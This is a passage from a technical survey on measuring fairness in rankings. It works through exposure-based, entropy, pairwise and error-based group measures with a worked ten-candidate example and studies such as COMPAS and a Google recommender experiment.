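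Randomisation suits a platform that shows candidates to thousands of employers. It helps less when a single employer makes one appointment from one list, because the candidate placed lower gets less attention and no later rankings make up for it.

### Attention over many searches

Similar averages can also hide differences in how attention is spread over time. Suppose two equally good candidates appear in two searches. One is second both times, with an average exposure of 0.63. The other is first once and tenth once, with an average of 0.64. A measure that uses averages gives them almost equal scores, although one of them gets little attention in half of the searches.

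*What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution of a person's attention with the distribution of that person's relevance. One of its measures uses standard deviations as well as means. Another is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one distribution would have to move to match the other. The system's unfairness is the largest distance for any person or group.

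They prove that, for a certain class of distances, the unfairness to the worst-treated group cannot exceed the unfairness to the worst-treated individual. Within that limit, group unfairness can still rise when individual unfairness falls. The researchers reordered rankings in four data sets to reduce individual unfairness. In one, which used artificial data, individual unfairness fell by 51% to 62%, depending on the distance used, but group unfairness rose by 36% to 125% by the measure based on means. Group unfairness could rise because it had started well below the limit.

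Balagopalan and colleagues also point out that attention can be harmful, as when a doctor comes first in a search for the worst doctors in a city. They give each search a positive or negative value and multiply the attention by it. When they left this value out, some rankings looked fairer than they were, especially in comparisons between groups.

### Inequality between and within groups

An exposure difference of zero can conceal great inequality inside each group. The generalised entropy index, which economists use for incomes, measures both kinds at once. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, apply it to the exposure of sellers, game publishers and breweries in recommendation systems. Let *s* be a person's exposure divided by the average exposure of all *M* people. The index is then

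$$\text{GEI}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{s_1^{\alpha}+s_2^{\alpha}+\dots+s_M^{\alpha}}{M}-1\right)$$

with special formulas for α = 0 and α = 1. It is zero if everyone has the same exposure. A low α gives more weight to people with very little attention, and a high α to people with a lot.

The index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within groups. To find the between-group part, we give every member of a group the group's average exposure and recalculate the index. The remainder is the within-group part. With α = 2 and logarithmic weights, the total for our ten people is 0.104 in any fixed ranking, because every ranking shares out the same ten weights. Reordering the people can change only how that total is split between the two parts.

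| Ranking | Between groups | Within groups | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 20% |
| Rankings 2 and 3 | 0.006 | 0.098 | 6% |
| Every B below every A | 0.044 | 0.060 | 43% |

Even when every B ranks below every A, most of the inequality is within the groups, because first place gets much more attention than fifth. A low between-group share is therefore not evidence that a ranking treats the groups equally. The share also depends on α, and for Ranking 1 it is 27% at α = 0.

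Li and colleagues tested eight methods for making recommendations fairer on three data sets, and the order of the methods by fairness often changed with α. The fairest method stayed the same on two of the data sets, but for beer recommendations one method was fairest at α = 0 and 0.5 and another at 1 and 2. The share of inequality explained by differences between groups depended on how the researchers grouped the companies. On the games platform Steam, this share was usually much larger when they grouped publishers by how much users played their games than when they grouped them by the number of games they offered.

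For a candidate ranking, the index does not show which group is ahead, so the auditor still needs the exposure difference. At α = 0, the formula also divides by zero inside a logarithm if some people get no exposure, as when users see only the top 20. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding one trillionth of the average exposure to every value. But a smaller amount would give a higher index, and if half of the companies get no exposure, they add about 13.8 to it. By comparison, the index for our ten people, who all get some exposure, is 0.078. When some companies get no exposure, the index at α = 0 therefore mostly reflects how many there are and the size of the amount added.

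## Comparing pairs of people from different groups

Pairwise measures don't need the attention curve that exposure measures depend on or the cut-off that top-k measures depend on. The auditor takes every pair made up of one person from each group and checks who ranks higher. The auditor can then count how often each group's member ranks higher and, if true scores are available, how often the person with the higher true score does.

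### Which group ranks higher

Suppose we pick one A and one B at random. Under pairwise statistical parity, each is equally likely to rank above the other. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, suggest this standard for groups that are too different to compare on merit, or that nobody can reliably judge against each other. We write *b* ≻ *a* when a member of B ranks above a member of A, and # for the number of pairs that meet a condition. With group sizes *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>*, the parity difference is

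$$\text{Parity difference} = \frac{\#(b \succ a) - \#(a \succ b)}{n_A\, n_B}$$

In Ranking 1, B5 ranks above A3, A2 and A1, B4 above A2 and A1, and B3 above A1. The Bs win 6 of the 25 pairs and the As win 19, so the Bs' share minus the As' share is −0.52. In Rankings 2 and 3, the Bs win 10 pairs, and the difference is −0.20. Exact parity is impossible because 25 is odd, and the closest values are −0.04 and 0.04.

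The parity difference always ranges from −1, when every B is below every A, to 1, when every B is above every A. Schumacher and colleagues list fixed bounds among the properties a fairness measure should have, because they make rankings comparable. The parity difference is −1 for the lone protected person in last place, whose exposure difference was only −0.184, and for a list of 100 with all 50 Bs in the bottom half, which had an exposure difference of −0.097.

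The drawback is that a pair at the top counts the same as a pair at the bottom. If A5 and B5 swap places at the top of Ranking 3, the parity difference moves from −0.20 to −0.12, and swapping A1 and B1 at the bottom has the same effect. The exposure difference goes from −0.100 to +0.048 with the first swap, but only to −0.095 with the second. In the doctoral thesis *Ranking for Decision Making*, Kuhlman (2020) addresses this by calculating pairwise measures in a window that slides down the list, which shows where the groups diverge.

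The parity difference is also a rescaled gap in average rank. In Ranking 1, the average place is 4.2 for the As and 6.8 for the Bs. Doubling the gap of 2.6 and dividing by the number of people, ten, gives 0.52. An auditor can therefore use the Mann–Whitney test, a standard test that counts the same pairs. Of the 252 possible arrangements, 28 give the Bs six wins or fewer, so the p-value is 11%, compared with 38% for the test at every cut-off. The Mann–Whitney test does better here because the judges' bias lowers every B a little and the test uses the whole list at once, but its p-value is still just above the 10% level.

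With more than two groups, the auditor can count how often each group's members rank above the other person in mixed pairs. *FairFuse* (2022), a tool for combining several rankings into one, does this and then summarizes the results as a score from 0 (parity) to 1 (as unfair as possible).

Age and income don't divide people into natural groups. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, therefore compare every pair of people and count how often the older one ranks higher and how often the younger one does. They divide the absolute difference between these counts by the number of pairs, then subtract the result from 1 to get a fairness score. With two groups, the score reaches 1 only at parity, but its minimum is no longer fixed at 0 because the denominator also includes pairs within a group. Ranking 1 scores 1 − 13/45, or 0.71, and a list with every B last scores 0.44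 instead of 0. Their algorithm swaps neighbours until the score reaches a chosen level, and they prove that no other method can reach that level by reordering fewer pairs. Six swaps would bring Ranking 1 as close to parity as possible.

### Whether the better person ranks higher

True scores are needed to separate Ranking 2, which lists the Bs in reverse, from Ranking 3. Let *t* be a person's true score. Cross-group pair accuracy for group B is the fraction ranked correctly among the mixed pairs in which the B is truly better:

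$$\text{Accuracy}(B > A) = \frac{\#(b \succ a,\; t_b > t_a)}{\#(t_b > t_a)}$$

Exchanging the letters gives the accuracy for group A, and taking both people from the same group gives within-group accuracy. Narasimhan and colleagues arrange the results in a matrix. For Ranking 1, it looks like this:

| | Worse person is an A | Worse person is a B |
|---|---|---|
| Better person is an A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
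| Better person is a B | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Each entry covers ten pairs. The ranking is correct for all ten pairs where an A is truly better than a B, but for only six of the ten where a B is truly better than an A. The gap of −0.4 shows a bias against group B. Careless but unbiased judges would make mistakes in both directions, which would lower both cross-group entries.

An auditor needs all four entries. In Ranking 2, the within-group accuracy is 1.0 for the As but 0 for the Bs, because every pair of Bs is in the wrong order. The cross-group entries don't show this. They are 0.6 for the As and 0.4 for the Bs, a gap of −0.2, which looks milder than the gap in Ranking 1.

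The matrix is accurate only if the true scores are. If we used the recovered scores instead, every entry for Ranking 1 would be 1.0. Narasimhan and colleagues observe that people's judgements are sometimes more reliable within a group than across groups. For example, sports experts rate sports videos well and cooking experts rate cooking shows well, but few people can compare the two. For such cases, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest requiring equal accuracy only within groups. That would be a mistake for our judges, because their bias affects only the mixed pairs.

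### AUC and xAUC

Across all pairs in which one person has a higher true score, the ranking is right in 36 of 40, or 90%. With a yes-or-no true score, such as whether a borrower repaid, this overall accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure of predictive scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is an average of the four matrix entries, weighted by the number of pairs in each, so the same 90% could come from errors spread evenly over both groups.

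Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the xAUC, which is cross-group pair accuracy for yes-or-no true scores:

$$\text{xAUC}(B, A) = \frac{\#(b \succ a,\; t_b = 1,\; t_a = 0)}{\#(t_b = 1,\; t_a = 0)}$$

Suppose people with a true score of 4 or 5 are qualified and the rest are not. In Ranking 1, qualified Bs rank above unqualified As in five of six pairs (an xAUC of 0.83), and qualified As rank above unqualified Bs in all six. The gap shrinks from −0.4 to −0.17 because three of the four discordant pairs are between two qualified or two unqualified people, which xAUC does not count. Treating merit as a yes or no can therefore hide much of a bias.

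Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data to rank 6,167 defendants by how unlikely they were to reoffend. Within each group, the model was slightly more accurate for Black defendants, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.70 for white defendants. In comparisons across groups, it was less accurate for Black defendants. It ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently 60% of the time, but ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black defendant who reoffended violently 81% of the time. The company behind COMPAS had cited similar within-group AUCs in defence of its own scores, and this result shows why that defence is incomplete. In a data set on heart disease, men and women had the same within-group AUC, 0.768, but the cross-group figures were 0.795 for men and 0.737 for women.

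### Rank parity, rank equality and rank calibration

Kuhlman defines three pairwise measures for each group. Rank parity is the share of mixed pairs that the group wins, so the parity difference is the rank parity of B minus that of A. Rank equality error counts only the undeserved wins:

$$\text{Rank equality error}_A = \frac{\#(a \succ b,\; t_b > t_a)}{n_A\, n_B}$$

A high value favors the group, because it means the group's members often rank above people from the other group who should rank higher.

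Rank calibration error covers every pair that includes a member of the group, including pairs within it. If *D<sub>AB</sub>* is the number of discordant mixed pairs and *D<sub>BB</sub>* the number of discordant pairs of two Bs, then

$$\text{Rank calibration error}_B = \frac{D_{AB} + D_{BB}}{n_A\, n_B + n_B(n_B-1)/2}$$

| Measure, for A and for B | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
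| Rank parity | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Rank equality error | 0.16 and 0 | 0.24 and 0.16 | 0 and 0 |
| Rank calibration error | 0.11 and 0.11 | 0.29 and 0.57 | 0 and 0 |

Rank calibration error is the same for both groups in Ranking 1 because each of the four mistakes involves one A and one B, so it counts against both groups. When the groups are the same size, only mistakes within a group can make their errors differ. This measure, which is simpler than the related group error in the next section, would therefore not detect a bias like our judges', however strong it was.

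Kuhlman tested the measures on 10,000 simulated people. The baseline ranking had only random noise. In the biased rankings, one group's scores were too low, the other's were too high, or both. Under bias, the average gap between the groups across the sliding windows was 0.11 to 0.45 in rank parity and 0.29 to 0.60 in rank equality. The gap in rank calibration never exceeded 0.10. Kuhlman notes that a threshold of 0.11 on parity or equality would flag every biased case. But it would also flag the unbiased baseline, which had a rank equality gap of 0.14.

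Rank equality error and cross-group accuracy count the same mistakes but divide by different totals. For Ranking 1, the four mistakes are 16% of all mixed pairs and 40% of those in which a B is truly better. Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Fairness in Ranking as a Dissatisfaction Measure*, argue for dividing by all mixed pairs. Their example has four people, whose true order is A, B, A, A. If the first and third swap places, the As lose the only mixed pair in which they were better, an error rate of 100%, while the Bs lose one of two, or 50%. Yet the sequence of groups hasn't changed, and Fabris and colleagues see no reason to say that the As did worse. However, dividing by all mixed pairs makes mistakes against a group look rare if the group seldom has the better person. If both groups have the same true scores, as they do for Ranking 1, the two methods always agree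 on which group is worse off.

### An experiment on a live recommender system

In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google (2019) checked whether a large recommender system in live use ranked items from one sensitive group too low. The group, which they don't name, made up about 0.2% of all items.

Recommendations have no true scores, and clicks depend partly on position. For a small share of requests, the team therefore picked two relevant items at random and showed them in second and third place, in random order. If the user clicked on one, the team counted it as the better item for that user and checked whether the system had scored it higher. They compared items that had held users' attention equally well after the click, so that clickbait would not be counted as better.

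The team then retrained the system with a penalty that grew with the correlation between a clicked item's group and how far the system scored that item above the unclicked one. They used half of the random pairs for training and the other half to measure the result. The table gives the advantage of items outside the group, which is their pair accuracy divided by that of the group's items, minus one.

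| Pairs | Original system | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Both items from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Items from different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The accuracy gap was large only in the mixed pairs. The gap within groups arose partly because the small group's items were so alike that they were hard to tell apart, and it disappeared when the team removed very similar pairs. Retraining closed most of the gap in mixed pairs, partly by lowering the accuracy for the other items. That accuracy had been unusually high, which suggests that the system had been using group membership as a shortcut.

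Most of the live tests showed no change in overall user engagement. But with a group this small, even a considerable loss might not show up. The team published only ratios, so the absolute accuracies are unknown. The results come from one retrained model, picked at random from several.

In most mixed pairs, users clicked on the group's items less often than on others, and the original system ranked each group first about as often as users chose it. After retraining, the system ranked the group's items first more often than users chose them. Beutel and colleagues illustrate the tension with an extreme case. A system that gives every item its group's average click rate is right on average for both groups, but it always ranks one group above the other, so cross-group accuracy is 1 for one group and 0 for the other.

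The penalty has a fixed strength, so designers cannot choose how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Narasimhan and colleagues instead trained models to be as accurate as possible while keeping the cross-group gap below a set limit. They simulated 5,000 searches with 11 candidates each, about a tenth of them from the protected group. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.92 and a gap of 0.28. Training with a limit of 0.01 gave an AUC of 0.86 and a gap of 0.01. The penalty from Beutel and colleagues gave an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of 0.04.

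Fairer rankings were not always less accurate. On a data set of experts on web technology, the ordinary model ranked female experts above male non-experts 99% of the time, but male experts above female non-experts only 3% of the time. Limiting the gap between these rates reduced it from 0.96 to 0.10, and the AUC rose slightly, from 0.53 to 0.54. The penalty did slightly better, with a gap of 0.09 and an AUC of 0.55.

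### Dissatisfaction among the people ranked

People in a ranking want exposure, but it is less obvious what B5 loses by being below A4 in particular. Fabris and colleagues answer this from the point of view of what they call producers, such as the sellers or writers whose items a platform ranks. A producer who sees a less relevant item from the other group ranked above their own feels unfairly treated. Each such pair adds to the group's dissatisfaction, and dissatisfied producers may leave the platform.

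On this reading, the pairs should not all count the same, because a producer is more likely to notice an undeserving item in first place than one in 900th. Fabris and colleagues therefore weight each pair by the attention *F* that the favoured item receives. They call the result DIPS, for dissatisfaction induced by pairwise swaps. For group B, it is

$$\text{DIPS}_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{a \succ b} F(a)\, c(b,a)$$

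The sum runs over all mixed pairs in which the person from A ranks higher. The factor *c* is 1 if the person from B is truly better, 0 if worse, and between 0 and 1 for a tie, where 0.5 is recommended. *C* is the largest total that either group could reach, which puts both groups' scores on the same scale. With the logarithmic weights from the previous section, *C* is 14.7 for our ten people.

| | Dissatisfaction of the Bs | Dissatisfaction of the As |
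|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking 2 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Ranking 3 | 0.09 | 0 |

The 0.09 for Ranking 3 comes entirely from ties, which the system always breaks in favour of the As. Cross-group accuracy is 1.0 for both groups there, so it does not reflect this. In Ranking 2, the Bs lose six pairs they deserved to win and the As lose four, but three of the As' four losses are to B1, the weakest B, who is ranked second. If we ignore ties, this prominent mistake makes the As slightly more dissatisfied than the Bs.

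In a simulation with 1,000 items, Fabris and colleagues moved the 20 best items of the weaker group to the very top. DIPS for the other group rose above 0.5, while the rank equality error stayed far below 0.1. As they moved the 20 items to lower places instead, DIPS fell quickly and the rank equality error hardly changed.

They then used FA\*IR to require a minimum representation of women, with a 50% target, in a list of US startup founders ranked by the funding they had raised. The list had nine men for every woman. Women gained a lot of exposure, but the difference in DIPS between the groups stayed well below 0.1. The women who moved up had raised more money than most of the men, so few men were ranked below a woman who had raised less.

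Fabris and colleagues calculated the dissatisfaction in these results and didn't survey any producers. Their calculation assumes that people know how good their competitors are. A founder can look up a rival's funding, but a job applicant rarely sees the other CVs.

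## Measuring recovery error separately for each group

Cross-group pair accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so ranking someone worth 4 above B5 counts the same as ranking someone worth 1 above B5. Ahnert and colleagues proposed the group-conditioned weighted Kemeny distance, or group error for short, which compares a recovered ranking with the true scores, gives more weight to larger mistakes, and produces a separate figure for each group. It builds on two older measures.

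### From Kemeny distance to group error

The Kemeny distance is the number of discordant pairs. It is 4 for Ranking 1, 20 for Ranking 2 and 0 for Ranking 3. Longer lists have more pairs that could be discordant, so analysts need to normalize the count before comparing lists of different lengths.

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, weight each discordant pair by the square of the gap between the two true scores, so that swapping two nearly equal people costs little. With *n* people and scores *w*, their weighted Kemeny distance is

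$$D_w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n\lVert w\rVert^2}\sum_{\text{discordant pairs}}(w_i-w_j)^2}$$

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared scores. The factor 2*n* links this distance to errors in the scores. Two people can only change places if the errors in their estimated scores add up to at least the gap between them. The squared gap is then at most twice the sum of their squared errors. Each person belongs to *n* − 1 pairs, so adding up all the discordant pairs gives at most 2*n* times the total squared error. The weighted distance therefore never exceeds the relative error of the scores, which is the length of the error vector divided by the length of *w*.

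This scaling does not suit a comparison of groups. The mistakes that affect a group include pairs with people outside it, so the group's own size and scores are the wrong things to divide by. The largest possible value is also not 1. If the scores sum to zero, a completely reversed ranking gets 0.71. And the result depends on the constant that the analyst adds to the scores, because ‖*w*‖ changes while the gaps do not. Ranking 1 gets 0.04 with true scores of 1 to 5, but 0.10 if we shift them to sum to zero. (Negahban and colleagues avoid this problem because their *w* are strengths, the *e<sup>s</sup>* of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which have no free additive constant.)

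Ahnert and colleagues therefore keep only the pairs with at least one member of the group, and divide by the squared gaps of all such pairs. For a group *G* with true scores *t*,

$$D_G = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{discordant pairs involving } G}(t_i-t_j)^2}{\sum_{\text{all pairs involving } G}(t_i-t_j)^2}}$$

The denominator is the value the numerator would have if every pair were in the wrong order, so the group error lies between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change it. The error difference is B's group error minus A's, so a positive value means the ranking is less accurate for B, the protected group.

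In the paper, both sums run over *i* < *j* with *j* in the group. Taken literally, this drops a mixed pair whenever the group's member comes first in the numbering. Software should count each pair that involves the group exactly once.

### The three rankings

The table shows the sum of squared gaps for each type of pair. Each group's error combines its own pairs with the mixed pairs, so both denominators are 50 + 100 = 150.

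| | All pairs | Discordant, Ranking 1 | Discordant, Ranking 2 | Discordant, Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of two As | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs of two Bs | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Mixed pairs | 100 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Group error of A | | √(4/150) = 0.163 | √(50/150) = 0.577 | 0 |
| Group error of B | | √(4/150) = 0.163 | √(100/150) = 0.816 | 0 |
| Error difference | | 0 | 0.239 | 0 |

Squaring makes large mistakes dominate the sum. In Ranking 2, A1 ranks above B5, a gap of four points, and this one pair adds 16. The four mistakes in Ranking 1 add only 4 in total.

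Because of the square root, a group's error can look large even when only a small share of the squared gaps is in the wrong order. For example, an error of 0.163 means that only 2.7% of the squared gaps are in the wrong order. Shuffling the names puts half of them in the wrong order on average, which corresponds to an error of about 0.71 rather than 0.5, so the Bs' error of 0.816 in Ranking 2 is worse than chance.

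An auditor also has to decide whether to compute group error from the scores themselves or from strengths. With strengths, which Negahban and colleagues use, the group error for Ranking 1 rises from 0.163 to 0.216. Strengths grow exponentially with the score, so mistakes near the top count much more, and placing A4 above B5 accounts for 86% of the discordant sum instead of 25%. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) notes that ranking has no readily computable error like the one in classification, and that pairwise error measures such as rank calibration error assume a true rank for each candidate. Group error needs the sizes of the gaps between candidates as well as their true order.

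### Why a uniform bias leaves the difference at zero

The error difference is zero for Ranking 1, although the judges took 1.5 points off every B. Even a much stronger bias would not change this:

| Points taken off every B | Group error of A | Group error of B | Error difference | Mixed pairs with a better B that the ranking gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
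| 2.5 | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| 3.5 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| 4.5 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

In the last row, every A ranks above every B, which is the worst possible result for group B by any measure of representation.

The reason is the same as for rank calibration error, where each mixed mistake counts against both groups. Let *W<sub>A</sub>* and *W<sub>B</sub>* be the discordant sums within each group and *C* the discordant sum for the mixed pairs. *C* is part of both group errors. If the groups have the same size and the same distribution of true scores, the two denominators are equal as well. Calling that denominator *S*, we get

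$$D_B^2 - D_A^2 = \frac{(W_B + C) - (W_A + C)}{S} = \frac{W_B - W_A}{S}$$

The mixed pairs cancel out, and only mistakes within the groups are left, which a uniform bias never causes.

Mixed pairs still affect the error difference through the square root. Suppose B4 and B5 trade places in Ranking 3, which is otherwise perfect. The group errors become 0.115 for B and 0.082 for A, a difference of 0.034. The same swap in Ranking 1 gives 0.231 and 0.216, a difference of 0.015. The more mistakes a ranking already contains, the less a mistake within one group changes the error difference.

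A bias that varies within the group can show up in the error difference. Suppose the judges see everyone correctly except B5, whom they mark down by 2.5 points. B5 then drops behind A4, A3, B4 and B3. The group errors are 0.258 for B and 0.183 for A, a difference of 0.076, although this bias totals only 2.5 points across the group, compared with 7.5 for the uniform one. In Ahnert and colleagues' simulations, where the bias also varied from person to person, the error difference hardly changed unless people who had already done well got more of the comparisons.

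### When one group is smaller

When the groups differ in size, mistakes between an A and a B no longer cancel. Suppose there are five Bs and 20 As, four at each true score, and the judges again take 1.5 points off every B. Each A with a true score from 1 to 4 then ranks above the B whose true score is one point higher, which makes 16 discordant pairs. The denominator is 450 for the Bs, so their group error is √(16/450), or 0.189. The denominator is 1,200 for the As, so their group error is √(16/1,200), or 0.115. The error difference is 0.073.

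The ratio between the two errors, 1.63, depends only on the group sizes. If a group makes up a fraction *p* of the list and both groups have the same distribution of scores, pairs that involve the group account for a fraction *p*(2 − *p*) of the total squared gaps. This is 36% for a minority of 20% and 96% for the other 80%, so the same 16 mistakes make up a larger share of the minority's total. The ratio between the errors is the square root of 0.96/0.36, which is 1.63.

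The error difference does not show which group the bias hurts. If the judges took 1.5 points off every A instead, there would again be 16 discordant pairs, each with a gap of one point, and the error difference would again be 0.073. The minority's ranks would be less accurate because its members would be too high. Group bias concentrates mistakes in the mixed pairs, so errors are not comparable between groups of different sizes, although Ahnert and colleagues say that their denominator makes them so. Their claim is true when mistakes fall evenly on all pairs, as in a random order, where both groups have an error of about 0.71 whatever their sizes.

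A simple remedy is to divide each of the three sums by its own total and take the square root. For Ranking 1, this gives 0 for pairs of As, 0 for pairs of Bs and 0.2 for mixed pairs. For Ranking 2, it gives 0, 1 and 0.71. The auditor can then see which type of pair contains the disorder, and can use cross-group pair accuracy to see which group is disadvantaged in the mixed pairs.

### Errors in the scores

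The recovery procedure also estimates a score for each person, so an auditor who has the true scores can compare them with the estimates. This can reveal a bias that doesn't change the order. If the judges take only half a point off every B, the ranking is still perfect, but the recovered scores put every B half a point too low relative to the As.

The true and recovered scores must have the same zero point to be compared. If each set sums to zero, A5 and B5 both have a true score of 2, but their recovered scores are 2.75 and 1.25. Every A's recovered score is 0.75 too high and every B's is 0.75 too low. The average absolute error ignores direction, so it is 0.75 for both groups and doesn't reveal the bias. The average signed error is +0.75 for the As and −0.75 for the Bs. Subtracting the A average from the B average gives the bias, −1.5.

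The absolute error also depends on how the analyst sets the zero point of the scores. Instead of making the scores sum to zero, analysts can fix one person's score at zero, a convention that Fang and colleagues also describe as common.

| Convention | Error of each A | Error of each B | Absolute error, B minus A | Signed error, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to zero | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.5 |
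| A3's score is zero | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| B3's score is zero | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Depending on the convention, the absolute error is the same for both groups, larger for the Bs or larger for the As. The signed gap is the same under every convention, because a constant added to all the scores cancels out. The group sizes also affect the absolute error. With five Bs and 20 As, scores that sum to zero would be 0.3 too high for each A and 1.2 too low for each B, but the signed gap would still be −1.5.

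Squared errors have the same weakness as absolute errors. Beutel and colleagues prove that equal mean squared error across groups does not guarantee pairwise fairness. In Ranking 1, for example, with scores that sum to zero, the mean squared error is 0.56 for both groups, but cross-group pair accuracy is 0.6 for the Bs and 1.0 for the As.

*Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) draws the same distinction for systems that predict how much people will like something, such as a university course. Its "value unfairness" compares signed errors between groups, and its "absolute unfairness" compares the sizes of the errors. If predictions are half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men, there is value unfairness but no absolute unfairness. If predictions are off by two points in either direction for women and by at most one for men, absolute unfairness is high but value unfairness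 may be low. An auditor who wants to catch both bias and imprecision therefore needs both measures.

They also define versions that count only underestimates or only overestimates. Underestimation matters more when the main harm is a missed opportunity, as when a system fails to recommend a subject to a student who would excel in it. In our example, if the scores sum to zero, the average underestimate is 0.75 for the Bs and zero for the As.

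Such gaps can arise even when judgements are unbiased. Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses, with ratings that matched the students' real preferences. In some versions, most men liked science and most women did not. In others, students tended to rate only certain kinds of courses. Each imbalance raised all four kinds of unfairness, and the two together raised them further.

*Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that Yao and Huang average the errors within each group before taking the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If two people in group B are scored one point too high and two are scored one point too low, the group's average error is zero, although all four scores are wrong. To measure imprecision, an auditor should take each person's absolute error before averaging.

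All of this requires true scores on the same scale as the recovered ones. Real ages, for example, are in years, whereas recovered scores are in the units of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In that case, the auditor can fit a line that predicts recovered scores from ages and check whether one group tends to fall below it. The auditor doesn't need true scores under the equal-merit assumption, because the average true score is then the same in both groups. The signed gap of −1.5 is simply the difference between the groups' average recovered scores, −0.75 and 0.75 in this example.

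### How precise the scores are

Recovered scores also contain random errors, which shrink with more comparisons. Suppose two evenly matched people meet *m* times. The share of meetings that one of them wins has a standard error of 0.5/√*m*. Near 50%, each percentage point in this share changes the estimated gap between their scores by 0.04, so the standard error of the gap is about 2/√*m*, or 0.4 with 25 comparisons and 0.2 with 100. The same formula applies to one person's score after *m* comparisons with evenly matched opponents whose scores are already accurately known.

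Uneven matches provide less information because their results are easier to predict. If one person wins with probability *p*, the standard error is 1/√(*mp*(1 − *p*)). When opponents are two points apart, the stronger one wins 88% of the time, and 25 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.62, compared with 0.4 for an even match.

Precision can therefore differ between groups. Suppose each A has 100 comparisons and each B has 25, all with evenly matched, well-measured opponents. Two As who are one point apart would be ranked in the wrong order by chance about 0.02% of the time, compared with about 4% for two Bs. The error difference detects this disorder within group B. A positive error difference can simply mean that the protected group has had too few comparisons, in which case more would help.

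Only the mixed comparisons provide information about the gap between the groups. With 100 mixed comparisons between evenly matched people, the standard error of the estimated gap is at best 0.2. A bias of 1.5 points would then be obvious, and a bias of half a point would be two and a half standard errors from zero.

Statistical theory supports such calculations for much larger sets of people. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, show that the estimates are approximately normally distributed around the underlying scores even if very few of the possible pairs ever meet, and use this to build confidence intervals for individual ranks. They also show that maximum likelihood has the smallest possible average squared error in large samples, while the spectral method, which derives scores from a random walk between people who have met, does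 not. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) gives formulas for the variance of each score in a wider family of models. According to Fang and colleagues, such results usually require that people have similar numbers of comparisons, because those with few can make other people's scores converge more slowly. An auditor should therefore be careful with the formulas if one group rarely appears in the data.

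A small standard error doesn't rule out bias. With 10,000 comparisons per person, the standard error in our example would be about 0.02, but every B's score would still be 0.75 too low.

### An interval for the error difference

Ferrara's warning about small groups applies to the error difference as well. In our list of ten, the swap of B4 and B5 alone moved it by 0.015 or 0.034. The auditor can estimate how much chance affects the result by bootstrapping the comparisons:

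1. For each pair that met *m* times, draw *m* results at random from that pair's recorded results, with replacement.
2. Recover new scores and a new ranking from the resampled results.
3. Compute both group errors against the same true scores as before, and subtract.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Both group errors must come from the same resampled ranking, because mixed mistakes affect both. If each judge made many comparisons, it is better to resample whole judges, since one judge's errors tend to be alike. If each pair was compared only once, as in the face data, step 1 would return the original results every time, so the auditor can instead draw from the whole list of comparisons or use the fitted model to simulate new winners.

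Some resamples may leave a person with no wins, which gives that person an infinitely low score. Fang and colleagues mention a standard remedy, adding a small penalty for extreme scores so that a finite estimate always exists.

Bootstrapping works less well for ranks than for scores. Hall and Miller (2009) prove in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that the standard bootstrap can fail when some scores are tied or nearly tied, even with unlimited data. Suppose the judges see two people as equally good, so that each has a 50% chance of ranking higher. If one of them comes out one standard error ahead by luck, the resamples are drawn from data that contain this lead. The same person then ranks higher in about 84% of them, which makes the order look much more certain than it is.

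Their remedy is to draw fewer comparisons in each resample than the data contain. If each resample uses only 10 of 100 comparisons, the same lead is small compared with the noise in the resample, and the person comes out ahead about 62% of the time. But a resample that is too small is also inaccurate. In the simplest setting they study, the best size grows with the square root of the number of observations, but the exact size is hard to determine. Small resamples also make infinite scores more likely, so the penalty becomes more important.

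*An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) goes further and advises against bootstrap intervals for ranks, because they tend to be too short when the differences between institutions such as hospitals are small, as they often are. The error difference is less sensitive to this problem than individual ranks are, because squared gaps give little weight to a swap between people with similar true scores. But the problem arises when perceived scores are close, and bias can give similar perceived scores to people whose true scores are far apart. If the judges took exactly two points off every B, B5 and A3 would have the same perceived score, and each swap between them would change the discordant sum by 4.

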